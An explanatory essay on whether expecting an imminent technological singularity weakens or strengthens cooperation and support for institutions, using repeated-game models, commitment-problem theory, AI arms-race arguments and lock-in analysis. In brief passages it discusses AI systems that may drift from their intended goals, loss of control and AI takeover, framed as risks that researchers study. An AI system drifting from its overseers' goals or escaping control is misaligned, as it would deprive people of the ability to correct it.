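# Should belief in an imminent technological singularity change how people cooperate and support shared institutions?

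## What the question asks and the theory it rests on

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence improves so fast that nobody can use the past to predict what comes after. Some people expect one within years. A person's AI timeline is their estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, and a short timeline is one of a few years or less. "The transition" means the expected break with the past, whatever it brings.

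Much cooperation depends on people expecting the world to go on roughly as before. A supplier delivers good parts because it hopes for next year's order. Shared institutions, such as treaty bodies and regulators, are standing arrangements that many parties pay for and benefit from over time. A state pays into them because it expects to be around for the benefits. Someone who thinks the familiar world will last only three more years may see less reason to cooperate in either way.

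Experiments and surveys can partly settle whether the belief changes behaviour. Whether it should depends on what a clear-headed person would do given the belief. The two answers can differ, since people might break agreements they have every reason to keep, out of panic or fatalism, or carry on out of habit when they have good reason to change course. "Should" can also mean either what serves the believer or what would be best for everyone concerned, and much of the theory is about cases where those differ.

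People act on beliefs whether or not they are true, so the effect of this belief on cooperation is worth studying even though the singularity itself is disputed. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks a singularity is unlikely. His reasons, according to Riley Harris's summary of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, include that good ideas get harder to find and that one slow component can hold back a whole system. A reader of the summary replied that standard growth models still produce explosive growth, even with diminishing returns, once AI can do most useful work.

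### Where the idea comes from and who holds it

The word "singularity" goes back to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam (1958), in the obituary *John von Neumann*, recalled talk of accelerating technology "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. That sentence doesn't mention thinking machines, which entered the theory with the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

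Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, joined the two ideas and added a claim about cooperation. He argued that progress would continue even if every government feared the outcome, because a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that Vinge's 1983 statement of the idea lacked this competitive mechanism. They also argue that believing in a transformative AI itself creates pressure to be first.

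It is hard to say how many people now hold this belief, because pollsters mostly ask about danger and seldom about dates. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* comes closest to asking about a timeline. In its poll of 1,004 registered US voters at the turn of February and March 2026, 53% expected AI to change the way we live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43% in 2023, and another 34% expected "some" change. That is a much weaker belief than belief in a singularity. On danger, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned in September that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico survey of 2,064 US adults the same month, reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The "almost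 certainly" group averaged 12% across the survey's six countries, according to the Ukrainian news report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Individual forecasters do give dates, but they disagree. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, as Fisher and Severini report, puts the singularity in the mid-2040s. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, complains that "five to 20 years" has long been the standard answer and that the predicted date keeps moving back. So a sizeable minority of the public expects catastrophe and a majority expects large changes soon, but no figure here shows how many people expect a singularity by a particular year.

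### What people expect to happen

Belief in an imminent singularity concerns both when it will happen and what will follow. Three outcomes matter here because each changes the value of cooperation differently.

If the transition ends in human extinction, all payoffs stop, both for people who kept their word and for people who broke it, so a reputation built over decades is then worth nothing.

If the singularity brings abundance, payoffs continue but ordinary ones matter less. Someone who expects machines to make everyone rich has little reason to protect their reputation for the sake of later income. They also have less reason to cheat for money, which people who worry about the effect of such beliefs can easily overlook.

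Lock-in is a state in which the values or institutions of one period become very hard to change later. Anyone who expects it has a strong reason to care who holds power when the transition comes. O'Sullivan describes a familiar version, in which whoever builds human-level AI first gains permanent geopolitical dominance, and objects that this framing shuts out cooperation and restraint. It need not always do so, because someone who fears lock-in under a single winner might want a binding agreement with rivals even more.

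So two people with identical timelines can reach opposite conclusions about whether to honour an agreement.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. Take two AI companies that have promised each other to hold back new models until safety tests are finished. Each can keep the promise (cooperate) or quietly break it (defect). The payoffs, your own first, are:

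| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional names: the temptation T = 5, the reward R = 3, the punishment P = 1 and the sucker's payoff S = 0. You do better by defecting whatever the rival does, because you get 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. The rival reasons the same way, so you both defect and get 1 each, when you could each have had 3 by cooperating.

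Repetition changes this, because players can now answer today's conduct tomorrow. The simplest such policy is grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for good. To see when it works, let d be the discount factor, meaning how much a payoff in the next round is worth today as a fraction of the same payoff now. Against a grim-trigger player, cooperating for ever is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

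Defecting brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + d/(1 − d).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, that is, when d ≥ 0.5. In general the condition is

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) rescales the payoffs so that T is 1 and P is 0, which simplifies the same condition to r + d ≥ 1. The reward r is then 0.5. In the original payoffs, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14 when d = 0.9. When d = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 points and defecting about 5.7, so cooperation breaks down.

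A discount factor above the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Both players always defecting is also an equilibrium at any discount factor, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. Below the threshold, no threat can sustain steady mutual cooperation, because a player can always secure 1 per round by defecting, so no threat in this game can be harsher than grim trigger.

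### Adding a chance that the game ends

The weight that expected later dealings carry in the decision whether to cooperate now is known as the shadow of the future. A belief in an imminent transition shortens it, and the arithmetic is simple. Let h be the hazard rate, the chance per round that the transition happens if it has not happened yet, and suppose that it ends the game. A payoff in the next round then arrives only with probability 1 − h, so its value today drops from d to d(1 − h), and cooperation now requires

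d(1 − h) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Nash saw in the early 1950s that a fixed chance of ending and a fixed interest rate have the same effect in a repeated game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reports that experiments match the prediction that cooperation rises with the chance of another round.

If the players meet once a year and d is 0.95, cooperation survives any yearly hazard up to about 47%. Someone who sees an even chance of the transition within three years, with the same hazard each year, has a yearly hazard of about 21%, because 0.794 × 0.794 × 0.794 is roughly 0.5. The adjusted factor is then 0.95 × 0.794, or about 0.75, which is comfortably above the threshold for cooperation in this game, even though the timeline is very short by most people's standards.

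The result is less reassuring when players have different discount factors. Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, starts from the fact that grim trigger is then an equilibrium only if each player's factor is above a threshold, so one player who is too impatient rules out this equilibrium. Maor then asks what happens when neither player knows the other's factor. This is the usual situation with beliefs about timelines, since a rival's private expectations are hard to observe.

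Suppose, as a simple case, that you think your rival either plays grim trigger or always defects. If you try cooperating with a rival who always defects, you lose one point, in the first round. If the rival plays grim trigger, cooperating earns you 36 points more than defecting at a discount factor of 0.95, but only about 4 more at 0.75. So the patient player should try cooperating even if the chance that the rival plays grim trigger is only 3%, while the player with the short timeline needs a chance of about 20%. Short timelines therefore raise the amount of trust that cooperation requires well before they make it impossible.

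### When the players know the last round

A known end date undermines cooperation far more than a steady chance of ending does. Suppose both players know that round ten is the last. Neither can be rewarded or punished afterwards for what they do in that round, so both defect, as in the one-shot game. In round nine, both know that the other will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so cooperating gains them nothing and they defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so on its assumptions cooperation never starts.

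The argument can apply even though nobody knows the date of a singularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Becker and Cudd with observing that the players need only know that the chance of continuing will at some point become, and remain, too low to sustain cooperation. Suppose everyone agreed that the yearly hazard is negligible now but will jump to 60% in 2030 and stay there. In 2030 the adjusted factor would be 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, below the threshold, and both sides would defect. Because both can foresee this, they would also defect in 2029, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present.

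The argument's weak point is the assumption that "everyone agreed", which requires each side to know the year, know that the other knows it, and so on. Forecasters who differ by fifteen years are far from having that shared knowledge. Doubt about the other player's reasoning also weakens the argument. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player thinks there is some chance that the other just returns like for like, even a game of fixed length can have equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end. Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, gives another reason for caution. After the Second World War, von Neumann thought an almost immediate calamity extremely likely. None came, and Ulam suspected that an over-formal use of game theory was possibly to blame for this expectation.

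### Everyday dealings, rivals and slow institutions

"Cooperation" covers at least three activities, and the same belief affects them very differently. In everyday dealings, such as paying a supplier or keeping a promise to a colleague, the most important factor is how soon the other side can respond to a breach. The table uses the believer described above, who expects an even chance of the transition within three years and has a yearly discount factor of 0.95, and varies only the length of a round.

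| Time before the other side can respond | Factor without the belief | Factor with the belief | Above 0.5 with the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.996 | 0.977 | Yes |
| One year | 0.95 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Five years | 0.77 | 0.24 | No |

Most everyday dealings belong in the top row. A customer who does not pay in March gets no delivery in April, so expecting a singularity in 2029 barely changes the customer's incentive to pay.

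Restraint between rivals, such as two laboratories or two states that agree not to race, differs because the payoffs may also change. Suppose both expect lock-in, and being the only one to break the agreement gives a lasting advantage worth 20 extra points, at the other side's expense. Then T rises from 5 to 25, S falls from 0 to −20, and the threshold becomes 22/24, or about 0.92. With yearly rounds, a player with no thought of a transition still clears it at 0.95, but the believer, at 0.75, does not. If mutual restraint also makes a good outcome more likely for both and raises R from 3 to 13, the threshold returns to 0.5 and the agreement can hold. Much of the disagreement about racing concerns which of these numbers the belief changes most.

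Expecting a transition soon can weaken the case for investing in slow-acting institutions, even among parties who trust each other completely, because the benefit comes years after the investment and the hazard compounds over the wait. For someone with a yearly factor of 0.95, a benefit ten years away is worth about 60% of the same benefit today. For the believer it is worth about 6%. A treaty body or public fund that is an easy choice at 60% can look like a waste of money at 6%. But this calculation assumes that the transition wipes out the benefit. A regulator able to halt an unsafe training run might do most of its good in the years the believer is worried about, so a short timeline could raise the value of building one, provided it can be ready in time.

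## The case that expecting a singularity weakens the reasons to cooperate

Expecting a singularity may lead both states and laboratories to cooperate less. A state may stop paying into a treaty body because it thinks too little time remains for the benefits to justify the cost. A laboratory may break a safety agreement because it thinks plenty of time remains, and that whoever is ahead at the transition will control most of the future. These arguments rest on different assumptions, including opposite ones about how much time remains.

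### A shorter horizon

Suppose someone who is not otherwise impatient thinks the transition has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year (an even chance within a little over three years) and will end all dealings when it does. Partners who meet every week then have a chance of about 0.996 of meeting again (0.8 to the power 1/52), far above the 0.5 needed to sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. For parties who deal with each other once every five years, the chance is only 0.33 (0.8⁵), so the threat of losing later dealings is too weak to sustain cooperation.

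The belief can therefore ruin an agreement between governments that is reviewed every five years. Reviewing it every year would raise the chance of another round to 0.8, which could save the agreement if a year is long enough to detect cheating.

Institutions whose benefits arrive slowly lose more of their value. Suppose one yields a benefit of 1 a year forever. At a discount rate of 3%, those benefits are worth 1/0.03, or 33.3, today. A believer who expects a 20% chance of the transition each year also multiplies each year's benefit by the chance that the transition has not yet happened, so each year counts for only 0.8/1.03, or 0.777, of the year before. The total falls to 0.777/(1 − 0.777), or about 3.5.

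| Value today of a benefit of 1 a year | Benefits start next year | Benefits start five years later |
|---|---|---|
| No transition expected | 33.3 | 28.8 |
| 20% yearly chance of a transition that ends the benefits | 3.5 | 1.0 |

A five-year delay reduces the institution's value by 14% for the ordinary planner and by 72% for the believer. If the institution costs 5 to set up, the ordinary planner should build it even with the delay, but the believer should not build it even without the delay.

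Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, thinks people in San Francisco do reason like this. Wang's *2025 letter* describes a party where a guest said that nobody had to worry about the future of manufacturing any more because AI would solve it, and another where someone said the same about climate change. Wang complains that treating AI as either salvation or doom makes thinking "obsessively short term". People lose interest in the problems of the next five or ten years because they expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to have changed everything by then.

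Wang also sees this logic in American policy. The Biden administration's 2022 export controls on advanced chips may push Chinese companies to develop their own alternatives. That is a serious drawback for anyone planning for decades, but it barely matters to someone who expects the competition to be over in years. A Big Think article about the letter adds that such thinking makes building long-term institutions feel irrelevant, which is a fair inference, though the wording isn't Wang's. Wang's evidence is largely conversations at parties, so it shows that some people close to the industry think this way but not how many. Some believers have also stopped saving for retirement, by the same reasoning.

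### Whether payoffs really stop at the transition

The figure of 3.5 depends on the institution being worthless from the day of the transition. If a share s of its yearly benefit continues after that day, its value is about 3.5 + 29.9s. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction, and expects the institution to carry on as before if humanity survives, would set s at 0.5 and value it at 18.4. The institution that costs 5 is worth building when s is above about 5%, or above about 14% if the benefits start five years late.

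The horizon argument therefore needs both a short timeline and near certainty that the transition will wipe out what the institution does. Someone can expect AI to change everything soon without believing the second part. The right value of s also varies by institution. If machines make everyone rich, a pension fund may have little left to do, while a court that settles disputes over who owns the machines may have more work than ever. Anyone who expects lock-in has a reason to build good institutions quickly, because those in force at the transition would last unusually long.

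The same correction applies to relationships. With a 20% yearly hazard, if parties who deal every five years think their relationship has roughly a one-in-four chance of surviving the transition, their chance of another round goes back up to 0.5. Two large states might well think so, though two start-ups might not. Wang rejects the assumption altogether and expects a long future after 2027, the year superintelligence arrives in the widely read scenario *AI 2027*.

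### A larger final prize

The other argument is about who will control the distant future, so it applies even to people who care about that future. Its main term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* recounts that Bostrom defined it as a lead in technology and other respects large enough for "complete world domination". If breaking an agreement could bring such a lead, the usual threat of retaliation fails as a deterrent, because the victim may never be able to carry it out.

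A small change to the prisoner's dilemma makes this precise. Two laboratories get 3 a year each while both keep their promise, and 1 a year each after it collapses. Whoever breaks it first gets 5 that year. Let w be the chance that the breach also wins a lead that nobody can reverse, worth 5 a year for ever. If the attempt fails, the rival retaliates for good. With d as the yearly discount factor, keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it only when

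d ≥ 0.5/(1 − w).

The threshold is the ordinary 0.5 when w is zero, about 0.63 when w is 0.2, and 1 when w is 0.5. Nobody who discounts the future at all can meet a threshold of 1. When w is above 0.5, no threat of retaliation can sustain the agreement, however much the laboratories care about the future, because they can only retaliate against defectors who failed.

The political scientist James Fearon described the extreme case, which others later applied to AI. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Fearon points out that repeating the encounter does not help, however long the future, because whoever trusts wrongly may be killed.

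act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, a blog post, applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Cooperation over fisheries and the climate gets easier with time, on this account, because the parties deal with each other again and again and can see the damage that cheating does. In the most pessimistic picture of an AGI race, only one round counts, and much of what a rival is doing in it is hard to see. The post adds that claims about the prize need not be true to start a race, as long as the people deciding whether to build believe them. Fisher and Severini's point about belief and first-mover pressure was much the same. Formal models can reproduce the pattern: in a single-round game between the United States and China, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General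 Intelligence*, finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium even though mutual cooperation would bring the most growth.

### Why a fast shift in power can ruin a deal that both sides want

The gunslingers cannot trust each other because either could gain by striking first now. A deal can also fail when neither side would gain from a surprise attack, if both know that one of them will soon be much stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The deal would benefit everyone, but the side that grows stronger cannot bind itself to keep it.

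Suppose two states share a benefit of 1 a year. The incumbent would win a conflict now with probability 0.7. The challenger expects its AI programme to raise its own chance of winning to 0.8 next year. A conflict would permanently destroy a fifth of the benefit.

1. If they fight now, the incumbent can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56 a year, and the challenger 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24.
2. Both would therefore prefer a permanent split of, say, 0.6 for the incumbent and 0.4 for the challenger.
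3. Next year, however, the challenger could expect 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, by fighting. It would no longer settle for 0.4.
4. The incumbent can foresee that it will then have to make do with 0.36 at most. A patient incumbent therefore fights now, for 0.56, and both states lose the split they preferred.

Each side here knows the other's strength and motives perfectly, so better intelligence or diplomacy would not help. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. Fearon stresses that this can happen even if the declining state does not fear a later attack.

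Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalises the result. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that a peaceful deal would save. In a set-up like this one, very patient states end up in conflict when the rise in the challenger's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the benefit that survives a conflict, exceeds the share the conflict destroys. In the example, the rise is 0.5 and the surviving share is 0.8, so the product is 0.4, twice the 0.2 that the conflict would destroy. Any sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points would be enough to cause a conflict.

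Powell's condition covers more than war. He finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and American politicians who use wasteful means to protect a policy from their successors. In each case, someone can secure a share of the future now by doing something that destroys part of it. A country or company that abandons an agreed pause and races for superintelligence would be doing the same if racing makes a disaster more likely.

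Fearon's main historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger, so there was little point in making it. Fearon thinks the fear of decline made German leaders more willing to take risks, but probably did not cause the war by itself.

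Patience makes fighting more likely here, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it supports cooperation. In the example, the most the challenger can offer the incumbent is the whole benefit this year, then 0.36 a year once the challenger has grown strong. An incumbent with a discount factor above about 0.69 fights, while one that cares little about later years takes the offer. Someone who thinks all payoffs end at the transition has no reason to fight over what comes afterwards.

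The horizon argument conflicts with the prize argument because the first requires payoffs to stop, while the second requires them to continue and go mostly to the winner. A person can hold both by splitting the probabilities between extinction and lock-in, but then each argument applies at only part of its strength. Or they can expect the transition to make money and reputation worthless while making power permanent. That belief is coherent, and it gives the case for weaker reasons to cooperate its strongest form, because it removes the ordinary rewards for keeping one's word and leaves only the prize for winning.

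The theory also suggests ways to avoid war. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. The equivalent for AI might be to share chips or put the most advanced project under joint control. It also matters whether power shifts suddenly. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that itself adds to military strength. In that model, states never fight as long as each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. The danger comes from a concession or an invention that suddenly changes those odds by a large amount.

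*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and concludes that the risk of a pre-emptive war is significant in the period before one state develops superintelligence. This warning about what states might do depends on how large and sudden they expect the shift in power to be.

### The argument that one's own side must arrive first

In Washington, the prize argument has mostly been about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to the period after ChatGPT's release, when it became popular in American policy circles to think that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. These ideas led to a strategy of slowing China down by restricting its supply of chips.

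Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the advantage that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when the ground war lasted 100 hours. He thought a lead of only months might be decisive if AI sped up its own development enough.

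He wrote that an international treaty on safety "seems fanciful". He argued that any government that took AI seriously enough to worry about accidents would also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good, so the temptation to cheat would be too strong. He contrasted this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so a secret programme to build more could not have overturned the balance. An agreement to hold back AI would leave no comparable margin of safety against cheating.

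Aschenbrenner did want cooperation eventually. He hoped democracies would build a lead of about two years and use part of it for safety, for instance by slowing down for six months at a critical point. Once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer China a share of the benefits and a guarantee against interference if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

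That last step runs into the commitment problem. If the United States had total military dominance, no rival could hold it to the guarantee. China could foresee this years in advance, which would give it a reason to act before the United States gained that dominance. Aschenbrenner saw part of this danger, since he expected strong incentives to attack a rival's computing centres early. But the theory suggests making the deal earlier than he proposed, while each side can still punish the other.

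The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the stakes in similar terms in September 2026, telling a Breitbart News event in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. The report suggests that he was partly addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so he may have put it this way partly to persuade them. His warning is also about losing to China, and someone could agree with it without expecting a singularity.

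Two months later, Bessent gave a speech in New York about a new dialogue with Beijing on advanced AI. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the two governments would exchange methods for testing models before release and tell each other about serious incidents, but would not commit to slowing down. Although Bessent had warned that a Chinese victory would leave no day after tomorrow, he was still willing to cooperate on matters that would not make the United States lose its lead.

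The AI company Anthropic sees winning as less decisive. In *2028* (2026), it calls on the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when it expects transformative AI to have arrived. Yet it objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic expects a continuing contest, in which a party that broke an agreement would still have to face the other side afterwards. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, though it thinks they will go best if America is far ahead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, since it competes with the Chinese laboratories whose access to chips it wants to restrict.

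None of the three recommends breaking an agreement that is already in force. Aschenbrenner comes closest, by advising against relying on a treaty until the United States has effectively won. Bessent and Anthropic want to compete and talk at the same time. Fearon and Powell explain why bargains fail but do not recommend breaking them. act65 hopes to change the game, for example by monitoring computing power so that racing becomes visible. Wang thinks the whole frame is mistaken. None of them argues that a short timeline excuses cheating in everyday dealings.

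Fear of a rival's lead does not always count against an agreement either. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which American analysts insist that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone. The president therefore proposes a joint regulatory regime, and China accepts.

### How decisive a lead would be

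The prize argument is much weaker if a leader cannot stay ahead, and Wang doubts that one could. He writes that Chinese laboratories are behind American ones, but not by years, and would probably follow closely if an American company reached superintelligence. He adds that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. That monopoly lasted four years, and the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

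Market evidence partly supports him. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the most used model in Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. New Chinese models were within a few per cent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. The Straits Times also reported that, on the day of Bessent's Breitbart remarks, American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from leading American systems. If the accusation is true, followers can obtain part of a leader's work without repeating it.

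But this evidence comes from today's pace of progress. Aschenbrenner's claim was about a period in which AI does the research and a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. A three-month gap that would be a nuisance now might be overwhelming in that period. Anthropic also expects an advantage in computing power to compound as models do more of the work of building their successors. The narrow gaps of 2025 and 2026 are therefore a reason to lower w, the chance that breaking an agreement wins an irreversible lead, but they aren't enough to conclude that w is small. Its size depends on whether rivals can copy or steal advances as fast as the leader makes them.

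The argument also depends on whether the loser can still do serious harm. Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence could find even the quietest nuclear submarines and destroy a rival's deterrent before it was used, but this was conjecture about weapons that did not exist. If a deterrent survives, the loser can still retaliate and the gunslinger comparison fails. Fearon himself doubted that cases as pure as the gunslingers' are common. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of striking first, but he found none who reasoned that this advantage made war inevitable whatever the diplomats agreed. He concluded that first-strike advantages usually reduce the number of workable bargains but still leave some.

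Finally, the winner has to be able to control what it builds. If racing makes a loss of control more likely, winning may be worth little even to the winner, which act65 calls the escape hatch. In the game with the two laboratories, if d is 0.95 and w is 0.6, breaking the promise is worth about 70 and keeping it 60, so w is high enough to rule out cooperation. If racing also brings an extra 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing after the first year, keeping the promise becomes the better choice, provided the rival keeps its promise too. A laboratory that expects its rival to race anyway will face much of the danger whatever it does, so holding back reduces its risk by less, and it may lose the lead.

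## The case that it makes coordination more valuable

Someone who expects a singularity within a few years may want agreements with rivals more than someone who expects none. Rules in force at the transition might last far longer than usual. There might be vastly more wealth to share, and nobody yet knows who will control it. A disaster would hit every side. A less obvious reason comes from bargaining theory, in which parties who expect to live under a deal for decades haggle longer over its terms.

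### Rules that could last for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Past governments have fallen to invaders and rebels, changed course when a leader died, or drifted from their founding ideals as new technology changed what people valued. AGI could weaken all these causes. Software doesn't age, and copies kept in many places would survive any local accident. Error-correcting codes, which store data with enough redundancy to repair damage, would keep the founding goals intact. An institution run by loyal AI systems would not depend on soldiers who might change sides, and if it also had no rival of comparable strength, very little could remove it.

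Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about keeping the AI systems loyal. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give such systems the intended goals, and even a loyal system might change as it learns. They suggest remedies such as resetting systems to a tested state and consulting a fresh copy of the original before large decisions. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate such drift if it wanted to.

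But they argue only that lock-in is feasible and say little about how likely it is. Their claim about millions of years also concerns an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and arm, which is very different from a small treaty body that happens to exist in 2029. The argument applies to such a body only if the body influences who ends up dominant, or on what terms. An agreement on joint control of advanced chips might do that, but an annual conference probably would not.

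Lock-in can still greatly change an institution's value. On the earlier figures, an institution must do more good each year after the transition than it does now for a believer who sees a 20% chance of transition each year to value it more than a planner who expects no transition would. A rule about who may command an army of machines, for example, could meet that condition, because it does little this year but would matter far more once such armies exist.

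### How long the mechanism takes to build

An institution can shape the transition only if it is ready in time. Suppose a mechanism, perhaps an inspection agreement, lapses 20 years from now and matters only if it is in place when the transition comes. If it takes n years to build and the yearly hazard is h, the chance that it is in place is

(1 − h)ⁿ − (1 − h)²⁰.

The first term is the chance that the transition hasn't happened by the time the mechanism is ready. The second is the chance that it still hasn't happened when the mechanism lapses.

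| Time to build | In place at a 5% yearly hazard | In place at a 20% yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Three years | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Five years | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Moving from the longer to the shorter timeline raises the value of mechanisms that take less than about three years to build and lowers the value of slower ones. The increase depends on the mechanisms wearing out. If they lasted forever, one that took a year to build would have a 95% chance of being in place when the singularity arrived under the longer timeline and an 80% chance under the shorter one, so the shorter timeline would reduce the value of quick mechanisms too. The argument is therefore strongest for mechanisms that wear out, such as treaties with an expiry date or trust between officials who will retire.

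The contrast with someone who barely believes in the transition is much larger. If they put the hazard at 0.1% a year, even the one-year mechanism has only about a 2% chance of being in place when it matters. They therefore have far less reason to build either mechanism than someone who puts the hazard at 5% or 20%.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note, draws a similar line between quick and slow work. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if the timeline is short, while supporting politicians in junior offices or building up a community of AI safety researchers in China is more valuable if it is long. The note also challenges the lock-in argument. It concludes that work to improve what follows if there is no AI takeover, as opposed to work to prevent one, probably has the most leverage if AI research becomes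 fully automated ten or more years from now. One reason is that humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover, so the improvements are more likely to matter. Leverage here means the effect of the work if a given timeline turns out to be right, so a person must still multiply it by the probability of that timeline. Someone torn between 2028 and 2040 should therefore keep the slow projects going, though this advice is of little use to someone nearly certain of a three-year timeline.

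Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that governments might rush through badly designed regulation, and note that good international norms usually take years or decades to work out. But they also want governance that can impose global rules much faster than countries normally negotiate and ratify treaties.

From the numbers above, we can roughly estimate how much quality a believer should give up for speed. At a 20% hazard, the one-year mechanism is about 2.5 times as likely to be in place as the five-year one, so the slow version is worth waiting for only if it is at least 2.5 times as good. At a 5% hazard, it needs to be only 1.4 times as good. But a hasty rule can also do harm. If the quick mechanism might do as much damage as a sound one does good, while the slow one is always sound, the quick one is the better choice only if its chance of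 being harmful is below 30% at the 20% hazard, or below 15% at the 5% hazard.

Lock-in makes this worse, because the mistake may be impossible to correct afterwards. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that can be changed only in a few approved ways, such as by democratic votes or moral reflection. They add that an institution could become more stable gradually, so its founders need not decide at the start what to make permanent. A government in a hurry could apply this by first agreeing on who makes decisions and how, and leaving most of the decisions themselves for later.

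### A much larger total to divide

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks the prize argument for racing gets the incentives wrong by treating the future as something that one side wins and the other loses. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asks what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources. A 2024 essay with the same title works through the answer. "Paretotopian" combines "utopian" with "Pareto", the economist who gave his name to changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

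The essay assumes that each doubling of resources is worth the same amount, so value follows the logarithm of what a party owns. If two states each own half of everything today, they can share the coming growth equally, or one can try to end up with 90% of the total. Suppose that a state that tries and fails gets none of the growth and keeps only what it owns now.

| Growth in total resources | Value of an equal share | Value of taking 90% | Risk of failure above which the attempt isn't worth it |
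|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |

With modest growth, a state might reasonably gamble on taking nearly everything even if it expects to fail more often than not. With thousandfold growth, a one-in-ten chance of failure is enough to deter it. The state that loses out also has less to fear, since 10% of the new total would still make it 200 times richer than it is today.

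The extra value of taking 90% is 0.59 in both rows, so on this formula greed is just as rewarding at great wealth. It is also riskier, because a greedy state has much more to lose. The essay concedes in a note that the formula gives equal rewards, and relies instead on the intuition that most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling a windfall of $100 million. That is probably true, but the argument holds without it if the risk of conflict is substantial.

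The case depends on belief in a singularity, because someone who expects the economy to grow by 3.5% a year sees no thousandfold gain to protect. The essay's argument requires that decision-makers understand the prospects in advance.

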